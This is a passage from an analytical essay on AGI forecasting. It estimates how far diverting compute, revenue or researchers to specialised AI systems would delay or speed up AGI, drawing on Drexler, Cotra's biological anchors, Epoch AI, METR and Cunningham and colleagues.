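| 50 billion active parameters | 20,000 tokens of summaries | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 59% |
| 50 billion active parameters | All 100,000 tokens | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ | None (21% more) |

In the second row, the orchestrator uses about 60% of the compute although it handles only a fifth of the tokens. In the third, it reads everything the specialists wrote, and this eliminates the saving even though reading takes less compute per token than writing. The collection might still be worth using because it gives better answers.

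*Orchestrating Intelligence* suggests that a smaller orchestrator may be enough if knowing what to ask matters more than knowing the answers. That seems plausible for routine work, where the same few specialists take part each time. In the drug example, though, knowing what to ask required understanding kidneys, dosing and clinical trials.

### Tools and agents

Drexler argued in 2019 that AGI agents offer no compelling value once services can do everything people want. An early sceptical response, *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), written after several conversations with him, called his ideas important but doubted many of his conclusions. One difficulty is the obvious market for a general agent, since someone who wants to get rich would pay for a system that finds its own ways to make money and needs hardly any supervision. Drexler himself lists such "money-maximizers" among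 the hardest problems for his model.

In 2016, the writer Gwern Branwen gave a broader reason to expect agents to outcompete tools, which he defined as systems that only inform or advise people. An agent can act without waiting for a person to follow its advice. It can also learn from the results of its actions and choose which data to collect and which computations to run. In the drug example, a tool would predict that the drug is safe, while an agent could order a test on patients with weak kidneys and revise its prediction based on the results.

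Drexler answers that speed matters most for tactical decisions, which people can delegate, while quality matters more for strategic ones. He expects senior decision-makers to keep control of strategy. Many may well want to, but keeping control could be expensive for a company whose competitors delegate more.

Branwen's argument is about autonomy, but a collection of specialists can be autonomous too. Drexler counts agents among the products that services can provide, and the Princeton proposal includes agents that design experiments, run them and update a shared knowledge graph. The argument therefore works only against a collection that needs a person to run each step.

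Training a whole system on the final outcome of long jobs could still favour a single model indirectly. Each part adapts to the others, so it becomes harder to replace one specialist without retraining the rest. Easy replacement is one of the main advantages that Belova and colleagues claim for their design.

### Replacement, form or route

If AGI means doing most economically valuable work, as in the RAND report, a set of fixed specialists with a small orchestrator would probably fall short, because a lot of that work involves unusual cases or crosses fields. A collection with a frontier model as its orchestrator has a much better chance of counting as AGI, but much of its generality would then come from that model.

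If AGI means being able to learn an unfamiliar task, whether a collection of specialists qualifies depends on the service that develops new services. A collection that could build a good Faroese translator or a new kind of toxicology model without human help would qualify, even if each specialist learned nothing after training. Drexler likewise writes that a broad, extensible and integrated set of services is itself general artificial intelligence. The Princeton method doesn't yet meet this standard, because people have to supply the texts and the starting graph for each new field.

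If "AGI" means a single self-directed agent, a collection of specialists could replace it. Belova and colleagues take roughly this view, arguing that if specialists together outperform people in every field, the practical need for one model with all the abilities becomes less clear. This is reasonable if customers only want the work done, but it depends on the specialists working together as Belova and colleagues hope.

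A collection of specialists could also lead to a general agent. Drexler accepts that advanced services would make AGI agents easier to build, and thinks someone will probably build one unless others actively prevent it. Services that design networks, generate training data and test new systems would be as useful for developing a general agent as for developing another specialist.

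## How long a delay would diverted compute cause?

If companies move a fixed share of their compute from general models to specialists, the delay will probably last months. If the shift also makes compute for general models grow more slowly, the delay could last years. Both estimates start from the equation for effective compute, *E* = *C* × *A*. Diverting chips lowers the physical compute, *C*, and the delay is the time growth takes to make up the loss.

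### Biological anchors

According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), forecasters based AI timelines on computing power long before language models existed. In 1988, Hans Moravec estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and used that to predict human-level AI by 2010. He later moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach around 2000 and predicted the late 2020s.

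Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" instead estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system. She made several estimates by comparison with biology, including one based on the computing capacity of a human brain and another based on all the computation in animals' brains over the course of evolution. She took a weighted average of these estimates, then projected trends in spending, chip prices and algorithms to find the year when effective compute would reach the requirement. Her median for AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution was about 2050.

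That date now looks too late to many forecasters. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra's forecasts were close for spending and chip prices but far too low for algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but later data from Epoch AI put the figure at about 200%. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year (3.6-fold from compute multiplied by 3.0-fold from algorithms), compared with the 3.6-fold total she had expected.

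Cotra's main source on algorithms was a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower, because researchers could not measure it directly. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other input.

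Such an error in the growth rate matters because growth compounds. Compute takes about 22 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude at 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years at 10.7-fold. By contrast, a tenfold error in the compute AGI requires moves the date by only about a year at the faster rate. When John Crox put Epoch's growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, the forecast moved to 2030. Nobody can check that date yet, but the exercise shows that the growth rate was the largest source of error among the inputs.

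### How current forecasts use compute

In Davidson's extension, described in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, progress in algorithms and hardware depends on research spending, and AI systems take over part of the research before AGI arrives. The AI Futures Project's model has a similar feedback loop, and compute enters it in two places.

Training compute multiplied by software efficiency determines how capable the best model is. The company uses a separate pool of compute for experiments. How many it runs depends on that pool and on the coding done by people and AI systems, and how much it learns from each one depends on "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The results make the software more efficient, which makes the next model more capable, and that model then does more of the coding and research. In most of the group's simulations,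 software contributes more than half of the progress towards AGI.

The model's main milestone is an Automated Coder, an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, comes later.

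The forecasters originally estimated how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs by extrapolating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In a later 2026 update, the AI Futures Project added two alternative methods, one based on company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up programmers. All three methods gave similar dates.

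In the simplest version of the programming method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Compute isn't an input to this calculation, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of diverting compute. The full model can, because its forecasters now simulate training runs explicitly, partly to test policies that reduce compute.

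They have not published a scenario in which companies move compute to specialised systems. Their forecasts assume that developers go as fast as technically feasible, which rules out a large shift. The closest figure comes from their December 2025 revision, in which lower projections for the leading company's compute and staff delayed a closely related milestone by about a year.

### Diverting a fixed share

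Suppose that compute for general models grows *g*-fold a year. A company moves a share *d* of it to specialists and keeps the same share there from then on. After *t* years, its general models have (1 − *d*) × *g*^*t* times the original compute instead of *g*^*t*. To catch up with the old path takes an extra time *τ*, for which (1 − *d*) × *g*^*τ* = 1. Solving for *τ* gives

delay in years = ln(1/(1 − *d*)) ÷ ln(*g*)

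Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that training compute for frontier language models grew about 5-fold a year, in data up to May 2024. At that rate, diverting half of the compute would cause a delay of one doubling time, which is 0.69 ÷ 1.61 = 0.43 years, or about 5 months. Diverting 90% would cause a delay of about 17 months.

Under the formula, the delay does not depend on how much compute AGI requires. If growth continues at the same rate, a company that permanently halves its compute supply reaches AGI 5 months later, whether AGI needs ten times or ten thousand times today's compute.

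If better algorithms add another 3-fold a year and the diversion doesn't affect that progress, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Halving the chips then causes a delay of only 3 months, and diverting 90% of them causes a delay of 10 months.

But researchers need chips to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that progress in algorithms depends only on the compute available for experiments:

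growth of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth of experiment compute

Here *λ* measures how much extra compute speeds up research, and *β* measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If a company halves its compute for both training and experiments, its algorithms eventually fall behind by as many months as its chips do, which brings the delay back up to 5 months. A halving at these growth rates therefore causes a delay of between roughly 3 and 5 months.

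The right figure within that range depends on how heavily research relies on people. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives labour about two-thirds of the weight and compute one-third. With those weights and the same number of researchers, halving the compute causes a delay of about 4 months. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives labour only 12–35% of the weight, which would put the delay nearer the upper limit. METR, which measures AI capabilities, describes its inputs as educated guesses.

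The growth rates are also uncertain. The table compares the round numbers used so far with two sets of published ones.

| Growth rates used | Compute per year | Algorithms per year | Delay if half is diverted | Delay if 90% is diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5-fold | 3-fold | 3.1 to 5.2 months | 10 to 17 months |
| Epoch's data in the biological anchors review | 3.6-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.5 to 6.5 months | 12 to 22 months |
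| METR | 2.6-fold | 5-fold | 3.2 to 8.7 months | 11 to 29 months |

In each row, the lower figure assumes that algorithms are unaffected, and the higher figure assumes that they fall behind as far as the chips do. The lower figures hardly differ, because all three sets imply that effective compute grows 10- to 15-fold a year. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also puts recent growth at about 10-fold. The higher figures differ more because they depend on compute growth alone.

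Estimates of compute growth differ partly because they count different things. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5-fold, so that company's compute would grow 3.4-fold a year. The compute in a single training run can grow faster while companies devote more of their chips to it and run them for longer, but they can't keep increasing either indefinitely. If a diversion affects experiments as well as training, the company's total compute is the better measure, so the lower growth rates and longer delays in the table are probably more realistic than those in the worked example.

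Progress in algorithms is even harder to measure. Whitfill and colleagues estimate it at about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2-fold to 37-fold. If compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithmic progress is unaffected, halving the compute would cause a delay of between 1.6 and 3.7 months across that interval.

### Two checks on the formula

Whitfill and colleagues also provide data for calculating the delay another way. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share nearly the same algorithms. Time horizon rose roughly as training compute to the power 0.454, so halving the compute would shorten the horizon by about 27%. If horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, ordinary progress would make up that loss in 0.454 × 7 = 3.2 months. At the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo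 now uses, it would take less than two months.

This agrees with the lower limit, although the data are limited. Most of the time horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and the relationship seemed to flatten for the largest models.

The other check uses a model from *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economics paper on international agreements to pause AI. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed, and compute doubles every six months. The pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, and also with the capability of the AI systems that help with the work.

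If a company halves its research compute at the start of this period, the pace falls to 71% of what it would have been. Gan's equation then gives about 22 months instead of 18. A 90% cut gives 33 months. These delays of 4 and 15 months are shorter than the 6 and 20 months that the formula gives for 4-fold compute growth. This is because the setback builds up gradually in Gan's model, and 18 months is too short for it to reach its full size. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* likewise treats effective training compute as a stock that grows over time, so training done before a cut still counts.

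A temporary diversion causes a much shorter delay. If the company in Gan's model halves its research compute for a year and then restores it, the whole period takes less than two months longer, because the company keeps adding chips during that year and most of the progress comes at the end of the period. Gan's numbers are assumptions for a scenario, not measurements, but the result should hold wherever compute grows quickly. A brief shift to specialised systems would have little effect on the date of AGI if companies kept buying chips and could later use them for general models.

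### Slower growth

A shift to specialists could also reduce the growth rate itself, for example if investors put a larger part of each year's new money into them. Suppose AGI needs 100 times today's compute, and set algorithms aside for the moment. At 5-fold growth a year, it arrives after

ln(100) ÷ ln(5) = 2.9 years

and at 3-fold growth after 4.2 years. The delay is 16 months, three times as long as for diverting half of the compute once.

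The delay is longer because slower growth has the same effect as diverting a larger share of compute each year. General models have 60% of the compute they would otherwise have had after one year, 36% after two, and only 12% by the time they reach the target. Diverting 88% at the start would cause the same delay.

The length of the delay now also depends on how far away AGI is. The same slowdown delays AGI by 8 months if only a 10-fold increase remains, and by 2.7 years if a 10,000-fold increase remains. The larger figure is Davidson's best guess for the gap between AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks and AGI.

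Progress in algorithms shortens these delays, but how much depends again on whether that progress needs the diverted chips. In the 100-fold case, if algorithms keep improving 3-fold a year, arrival moves from 1.7 to 2.1 years, a delay of about 5 months. If their progress slows in proportion to compute, arrival moves to 2.5 years, a delay of about 9 months.

Whitfill and colleagues have published the closest thing to a full forecast of this kind. In their model, halving the growth rate of research compute halves the growth rate of time horizons. If the model also includes a growing number of researchers, the growth rate of time horizons still falls by about 45%. Under OpenAI's spending projections, compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, Whitfill and colleagues project that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success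 rate, the delay is seven years.

These delays are so long partly because the slowdown lasts for the rest of the forecast. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress towards them happens while growth is still fast. The delays also depend on the shape of the relationship between compute and capability. When the researchers allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay for week-long tasks at a 50% success rate rose from two years to seven.

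However, the paper's baseline assumes that horizons double every seven months. If they now double about every four months, models will pass several of these milestones before the slowdown starts, and the delays will be much shorter. The paper also models a slowdown in one company's total compute, not a shift to specialised systems. Diverting compute to those systems would have the same effect only if it cut the growth of general research by a similar amount.

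Compute growth may slow even if nobody diverts anything. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. At OpenAI's recent growth of about 2.2-fold a year, a trillion-dollar cluster would be due around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it to around 2035. METR's forecast assumes that compute growth drops from 2.6-fold to 2-fold a year around 2030 and keeps falling. A given diversion takes longer to make up when growth is slower. If half of the chips were diverted, replacing them would take a year at 2-fold annual growth.

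### When the saving goes into training

The formula works in the other direction too. Suppose a company uses half of its compute for inference and half for developing general models. Routing requests to specialists saves 53% of the inference compute, as in the earlier worked example, and the company puts all of it into development. That share rises from 50% to 76.5% of the total, or by a factor of 1.53, and AGI arrives

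ln(1.53) ÷ ln(5) = 0.26 years

sooner, which is about 3 months. If algorithms add 3-fold a year and don't benefit from the extra chips, the gain is about 2 months.

Even if specialists needed no compute at all, the company could only double the compute it uses for development, which would bring AGI forward by at most 5 months. The delay from diverting compute, by contrast, grows without limit as *d* approaches 1. Companies that use a smaller share of their compute for inference have less to gain from specialists.

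In the invented example at the start, a company had trained its general model with 40 units of compute. It then either raised this to 67 by reinvesting its savings or cut it to 20 to build more specialists. With 5-fold growth, the first choice brings AGI forward by about 4 months and the second delays it by about 5.

The calculation takes the company's choice as given. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation from Epoch AI, instead calculates the split between training and inference together with investment and output. Such a model could in principle show how much of a saving on inference companies would reinvest and how much would be used up by higher customer demand.

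### What the formula leaves out

More compute may not remove every obstacle to AGI. Lifland adjusts his forecasts for a possible shortage of training data, and Kokotajlo says AI may still be far behind people at learning continuously from experience and at learning from few examples. Suppose general models have enough compute in 2030, but no method for continuous learning exists until 2032. A 5-month delay in compute would then not delay AGI, unless finding the method requires the diverted chips.

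AI systems might also improve their own software so quickly that compute matters less. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that once AI can fully automate AI development, it could produce far more advanced systems within months, even with a fixed supply of compute. Diverting compute could still delay the start of that process, but might have little effect afterwards. Whitfill and colleagues' model excludes this possibility by assuming that only more compute can speed up research. Forethought acknowledges that progress could be held back by the number of experiments a fixed supply of chips can run and by the time it takes to train each new model. In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, improvements in research taste alone were enough to make progress accelerate in 38% of simulations.

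The date also depends on which developer reaches AGI first. If that company keeps all its chips on general models while its rivals switch to specialised systems, *d* is zero for the forecast, even though the industry has diverted a lot of compute. The rivals' shift would affect the date only because they would make and share fewer discoveries.

Finally, nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires. At 15-fold growth a year, a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by two and a half years, far more than diverting half of the chips. The delay from a one-off cut is the same whatever the requirement is, so it is easier to estimate than the date. But the estimate assumes that some amount of compute would be enough. Lin, in *Biological anchors external review*, questions whether the designs of 2022 could reach AGI at any scale, and points out that researchers can't specify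 a set of designs that is sure to include one capable of reaching it. If AGI needs a design that nobody has found, moving researchers to specialised systems could delay it more than moving chips would.

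## Would a turn to specialised AI delay AGI or bring it nearer?

If customers voluntarily turn to specialised AI, AGI will probably arrive months earlier or later than it otherwise would. If only one laboratory specialised, the effect would be even smaller, because its rivals would keep developing general-purpose AI. A limit on every developer's compute could delay AGI by years. Many customers have begun to economise on frontier models, but the laboratories that build those models spend more every year.

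### What customers and laboratories are doing

Many companies now use or are testing AI-driven routing. In a late 2025 survey by the research firm IDC, 73% of about 100 respondents said they were doing so, according to The Daily Upside's *‘Modelmaxxing’ Replaces ‘Tokenmaxxing’ for Firms Grappling With AI Costs* (2026). In another IDC survey, 47% of 260 decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees reported using a Chinese model for at least one purpose, and 20% reported extensive use. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen typically cost less than $5 per million output tokens, compared with about $25 to $30 for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus. IDC cautions that its data don't show whether cost is the main reason for routing.

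These surveys count companies, and a company testing a router may send almost nothing through it. The share of tokens going to models of each size would be a better measure of a shift to specialised AI. Even a firm that has built its own specialised model can send it a small share of its tokens, as Thomson Reuters does at 5–10%.

Many of the cheaper models aren't specialised either. Kimi K3, whose release in July 2026 drew many companies' attention to open models, is a general-purpose model. Executives who spoke to Financial Express describe a mix of small or open models for summarising, classifying and extracting data, and frontier models for harder reasoning. Harish Doddala of the software company Harness says firms have become more deliberate but are not rushing towards small models. Deepak Dhanak of the coding start-up Rocket warns that the work of running an open model could cancel out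 the saving. According to OpenRouter, a common arrangement is for a frontier model to plan a job and cheaper models to carry out the routine steps. This reduces spending on frontier models but still depends on them.

The laboratories' spending shows little sign of a turn to specialised AI. Epoch AI estimates that compute is growing three- to fourfold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that frontier laboratories' staff grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that revenue has grown about threefold a year. At such rates, a laboratory could move much of its work to specialised products without shrinking its general research. If its compute triples in a year while the share for general models falls from 90% to 60%, general research still gets twice as much compute as before.

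### Moving people and investment

Some advocates of specialisation want to shift investment towards it. One proposal, called "artificial manifold intelligence", is to build a collection of specialist models that developers can combine and swap, instead of a single general model. Under this proposal, about 60% of AI investment would go into scaling general models and 40% into specialists. The current split, by the proposal's own guess, is about 90/10.

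The argument is that another thousand fine-tuned specialists may now be worth more than another trillion parameters. One piece of evidence is a 350-million-parameter model from Amazon researchers, which passed 78% of the tasks in a test of using software tools, while ChatGPT passed 26%. Companies similarly hire lawyers and engineers instead of one employee who does everything, and the manager who assigns the work has to know who is good at what, which is easier than being good at all of it. The proposal would still spend most of the money on scaling, because many good small models learn from large ones and would stop improving if the large ones did.

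ChatGPT is now a weak baseline, and assigning work can be much harder than the analogy suggests, as the diabetes drug case showed. Under the proposal, general models would lose a third of their funding. By the formula for a diverted share, that would delay AGI by about 3 months if compute grows 5-fold a year, or 5 months if it grows 2.6-fold. The proposal aims to get more useful AI sooner, and a delay of a few months is compatible with that.

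Even this may overstate the delay, because specialised models don't necessarily draw on the same people and chips. Most of the experts in other fields work outside AI companies, and fine-tuning a model like Harvey's takes few chips. If a frontier laboratory lost a fifth of its staff to specialised start-ups, it would return to its previous size in about four months, assuming its staff kept doubling every year. The delay could be much longer if those who left included the few people with the best judgement about which experiments to run.

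### Losing revenue to cheaper models

Specialised systems could also slow general research by taking revenue that helps pay for it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys the chips and data to produce still better models. Cheap competitors weaken the link between better models and revenue. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, explained in June 2026 how a company can keep its AI spending flat while its token use grows, partly through routing.

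Anthropic's 2025 figures give a sense of how large this effect could be. If specialised competitors had taken 30% of its $4.5 billion revenue, Anthropic would have lost $1.35 billion in sales but avoided $0.81 billion in serving costs, assuming a gross margin of 40%. Its gross profit would have fallen by $0.54 billion. Taking all of that from its $4.1 billion of R&D compute spending would have cut that spending by 13%, equivalent to a delay of about one month at 5-fold growth a year.

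Investors' reaction could matter more than the lost sales. If the lost sales had led investors to provide 30% less than the $5.2 billion needed to cover Anthropic's expected loss, the company would have had another $1.56 billion less to spend. Its R&D compute would then have fallen by half, and the delay would have grown to just over 5 months. If investors had decided that frontier models would never earn back their cost, funding could have grown more slowly for years, and the delay would have been much longer.

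Cunningham and colleagues likewise find that laboratories' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations and less on current revenue. They say that researchers still need to measure, among other things, how financing costs respond to better models. Without that measurement, nobody can say how many customers laboratories would have to lose before investors lost confidence.

Losing customers may help a laboratory's research for a while. If it has already committed to paying for its chips, it can run experiments on those that no longer serve customers. Competition among cheap models also gives it a reason to spend more on its most capable models, for which it can still charge high prices. Soumen Mandal, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects models for standard work to become commodities.

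That strategy works only if a laboratory can profit from being first. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told The Daily Upside that American frontier laboratories introduced all the major capabilities, such as coding and agents, and that everyone else reproduced them. In December 2026, the best open model was about three months behind. If imitators come to need only a few weeks to catch up, the first laboratory may not earn enough to pay for its next training run, and lost revenue could become the main cause of delay. The threefold annual growth in revenue suggests this has not happened yet.

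### When users stop paying for shared progress

The computer chip industry offers a precedent, because general-purpose chips lost some of their customers to specialised ones. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) describes how, for decades, sales of general-purpose processors (CPUs) paid for better chips, which attracted more customers and so funded further improvements. During that period, CPUs soon caught up with the specialised chips that companies designed for themselves.

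The cycle weakened when progress slowed. CPU performance per dollar improved by 48% a year at its peak but by only 8% from 2008 to 2013. According to Intel, customers who had replaced their PCs every four years began to wait five or six. The cost of building a leading-edge chip factory rose by 11% a year while the market grew by 5%, and the number of companies with such a factory fell from 25 to 4 in little more than a decade.

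Slower progress in CPUs makes specialised chips worthwhile for many more uses. If a specialised chip starts out *k* times as fast and stays the same while CPUs improve by a fraction *r* each year, they catch up after

ln(*k*) ÷ ln(1 + *r*) years

The table combines this calculation with Thompson and Spanuth's estimates of how many specialised chips a company must make to recover the cost of designing them.

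| Initial advantage | CPU progress per year | Chips needed to break even | Time until CPUs catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 48% | 83,000 | 12 years |
| 100-fold | 8% | 15,000 | 60 years |
| 2-fold | 48% | 1,000,000 | 1.8 years |
| 2-fold | 8% | 81,000 | 9 years |

Users who can't switch to specialised chips end up in what Thompson and Spanuth call the "slow lane". Some would gain little from the chips, some need too few of them, and some are small users who can't combine their demand. An equivalent slow lane in AI would contain rare and varied tasks for which nobody builds a specialised system. AGI has to handle these tasks, so a split in the market could delay it even while specialised AI improved quickly.

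General-purpose AI is still improving quickly, however. The price of a given level of performance falls 4.7- to 13-fold a year, so a specialised system with a hundredfold cost advantage would lose it in two to three years if its owner never updated it. In Thompson and Spanuth's account, general-purpose progress slows first, and the shift to specialised systems then slows it further. A mass move away from general-purpose models would therefore probably be a sign that their progress had already slowed. The move would itself delay AGI for a long time if the cost of each new generation also kept rising faster than revenue.

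The comparison with chips is imperfect because most specialised language models start from a general-purpose one. Their users still benefit from progress in general-purpose models, although those who download free weights don't pay for it. The shift to specialised chips also helped bring general-purpose AI nearer. The graphics chip, or GPU, was one of the specialised processors that drew users away from the CPU. Nvidia estimated in 2017 that a GPU could run one deep-learning program more than 35 times as fast as a CPU, and large general-purpose models came out of that speed-up.

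### Who keeps the saving

Routing can take money from a frontier laboratory or free chips for its research, depending on who does the routing. When a customer such as Coinbase sends a request to another company's cheaper model, the laboratory loses a sale. OpenAI still collects the same monthly fee when it sends a ChatGPT subscriber's question to a smaller model, and it has some computing capacity left over.

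If a laboratory puts all its spare capacity into general research, AGI could arrive up to 5 months sooner, assuming, as before, that inference takes half of its compute. The main reason to expect a smaller gain is that competition pushes laboratories to pass savings on as lower prices or higher usage limits. Customers then use more, and the spare capacity shrinks or disappears. Reinvestment is most likely to outweigh the lost sales while customers pay fixed fees, chips are scarce and laboratories do most of the routing themselves.

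### Specialists in AI research

A system that is good at programming and AI research could bring AGI nearer without being good at much else. Better algorithms make such a system more capable, and it then helps researchers find still better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop would sustain itself, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same. It happens if

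return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. On this scale, the effect of algorithms on capability is about 6.5, so doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

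For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from AI engineers' reported gains that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents came into use. The product is therefore about 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. The loop appears to be getting stronger, and they don't rule out it reaching the threshold soon.

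This conclusion depends heavily on the return to research. The threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency covers only pre-training, and Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates of 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year for all stages of development. With 10-fold growth, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, the return is lower and the threshold is higher, at about 19% for fourfold growth.

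A loop below the threshold still speeds up progress. With a product of 0.6, a lasting increase in the growth of outside research effort eventually has about 2.5 times its direct effect on the growth of algorithmic efficiency. If each point on the index raised research productivity by 12%, the multiplier would be about 4.5. The same multiplier would apply to a slowdown, so taking people and chips away from general research could slow it more than the simple delay formula suggests.

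The laboratories' own figures point to rapid change, though none directly measures research progress. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which staff reported being about four times as productive with AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported a 1.4- to 2-fold gain. At Anthropic, the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about 8-fold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, so it could still be small.

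These gains come mostly from general-purpose models trained heavily in programming, so they aren't clear evidence for specialisation. Specialised systems would matter if they could do the same research with less compute, or reach the threshold before a general-purpose model did. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster, but abilities that depend on scarce data, such as running a company or treating patients, might not. Cunningham and colleagues call this a narrow acceleration.

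Speeding up only some steps of AI development may also stop yielding gains. Suppose a training run divides its compute equally between two steps, and AI research makes one of them ten times as efficient. The run now needs 55% of the original compute, a 1.8-fold improvement. Even if that step took no compute at all, the improvement would be only twofold. AI does best on problems where tests are quick and take little compute, such as making code run faster. It does less well on problems like designing a new kind of network, where a test may require a full training run. AI systems specialised in research could outweigh every cause of delay described so far if they improved the hard steps too and the gains carried over to broad abilities.

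### Data, tools and a different route to AGI

Specialised systems can also supply general-purpose models with training data. Google's gold-medal version of Gemini, for example, had extra training on theorem-proving data, which a system like AlphaProof can produce in bulk. Most of the help seems to go the other way, from large models to the small ones that learn from them. This could change if laboratories ran short of reliable data before chips. Cunningham and colleagues list data as a possible bottleneck, but they cite work suggesting that most progress in algorithms lets developers do more with the data they have.

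A turn away from large language models might have a bigger effect if AGI needs a different kind of learning algorithm. Some people in AI safety expect that algorithm to resemble the one in the human brain. They point out that the brain's design has to fit in a fairly small genome, yet it lets people learn languages, found companies and invent rockets without a separate engineering project for each skill. On a radical version of this view, a human-level system could learn and run on something like a single gaming chip, using a thousandth of the compute that went into training language models in 2022. Getting from the new method's first impressive results to superhuman AI might then take at most 30 person-years of work and about two years.

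If this is right, chips aren't the scarce resource, and the delay formula doesn't apply. The date of AGI would depend on how many researchers look for the new algorithm. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by 5 to 10 years, because its success drew attention away from other ideas and led laboratories to stop publishing their research. A loss of interest in large language models could reverse that effect.

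But the specialisation that companies now pay for is unlikely to produce such a discovery. Most of it is fine-tuning language models for tasks such as legal research. Work on systems that learn from experience instead of human text, like the game-playing program AlphaZero, seems more promising.

There are also good reasons to doubt that the low-compute algorithm is close. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without agreeing on how it learns. Several alternatives to the transformer perform only about as well, which suggests that most of the recent gains came from scale. Storing the human brain's roughly 100 trillion connections at one byte each would take 100 terabytes, about 100 times as much memory as Mistral Large 4 needs. Much of the brain may be redundant, but the claim about a gaming chip remains a guess. A shift to specialised AI would bring AGI nearer by this route only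 if such an algorithm exists and the shift leads more people to look for it.

### A turn by one laboratory

Suppose the leading laboratory is three months ahead of its closest rival and moves 90% of its compute to specialised systems. If its compute grows 5-fold a year, it reaches AGI about 17 months later than it would have. The rival keeps to its schedule, so AGI arrives only three months later. The overall delay can't exceed the leader's head start unless the rival depends on the leader's discoveries.

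If a laboratory behind the leader turns to specialised AI, AGI could arrive sooner, because the leader could hire the researchers or rent the chips that the laboratory no longer needs.

### A turn by the whole market

Weaker demand for general-purpose models would affect all the laboratories at once, so none could simply take over from the others. But any of them could return to general research, and would have a strong reason to if AGI began to look close and profitable. A market shift could cause a long delay only if investors stayed away even then.

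*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, a 2022 essay written for a prize offered by the philanthropic Future Fund, predicted that AGI was more likely than not within 5 to 10 years, but that nobody would want it. It argues that, with equal data and compute, 1,000 narrow networks would beat one AGI at any real business or military objective. The AGI would also take longer to train and check, and it would run each request through an enormous network. Developers would therefore prove that AGI is possible and then not bother with it.

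On this view, few people would use AGI, but the forecast date for the first AGI system wouldn't change. The essay supports its bet with analogies to nature and industry, not measurements. It also assumes that a network with fixed weights can't carry out a plan of several steps because it won't remember which ones it has completed. Software agents already solve this by keeping a written record. The bet is more convincing for a known list of separate tasks than for work that crosses fields or changes often. Even if the essay is right about most customers, one well-funded developer who disagrees could still build AGI.

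### A turn by agreement between governments

A binding limit could stop that developer too. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that people can get almost everything they want from what he calls Tool AI. He would ban systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. He would still allow narrow systems with superhuman skills and general systems that only answer questions.

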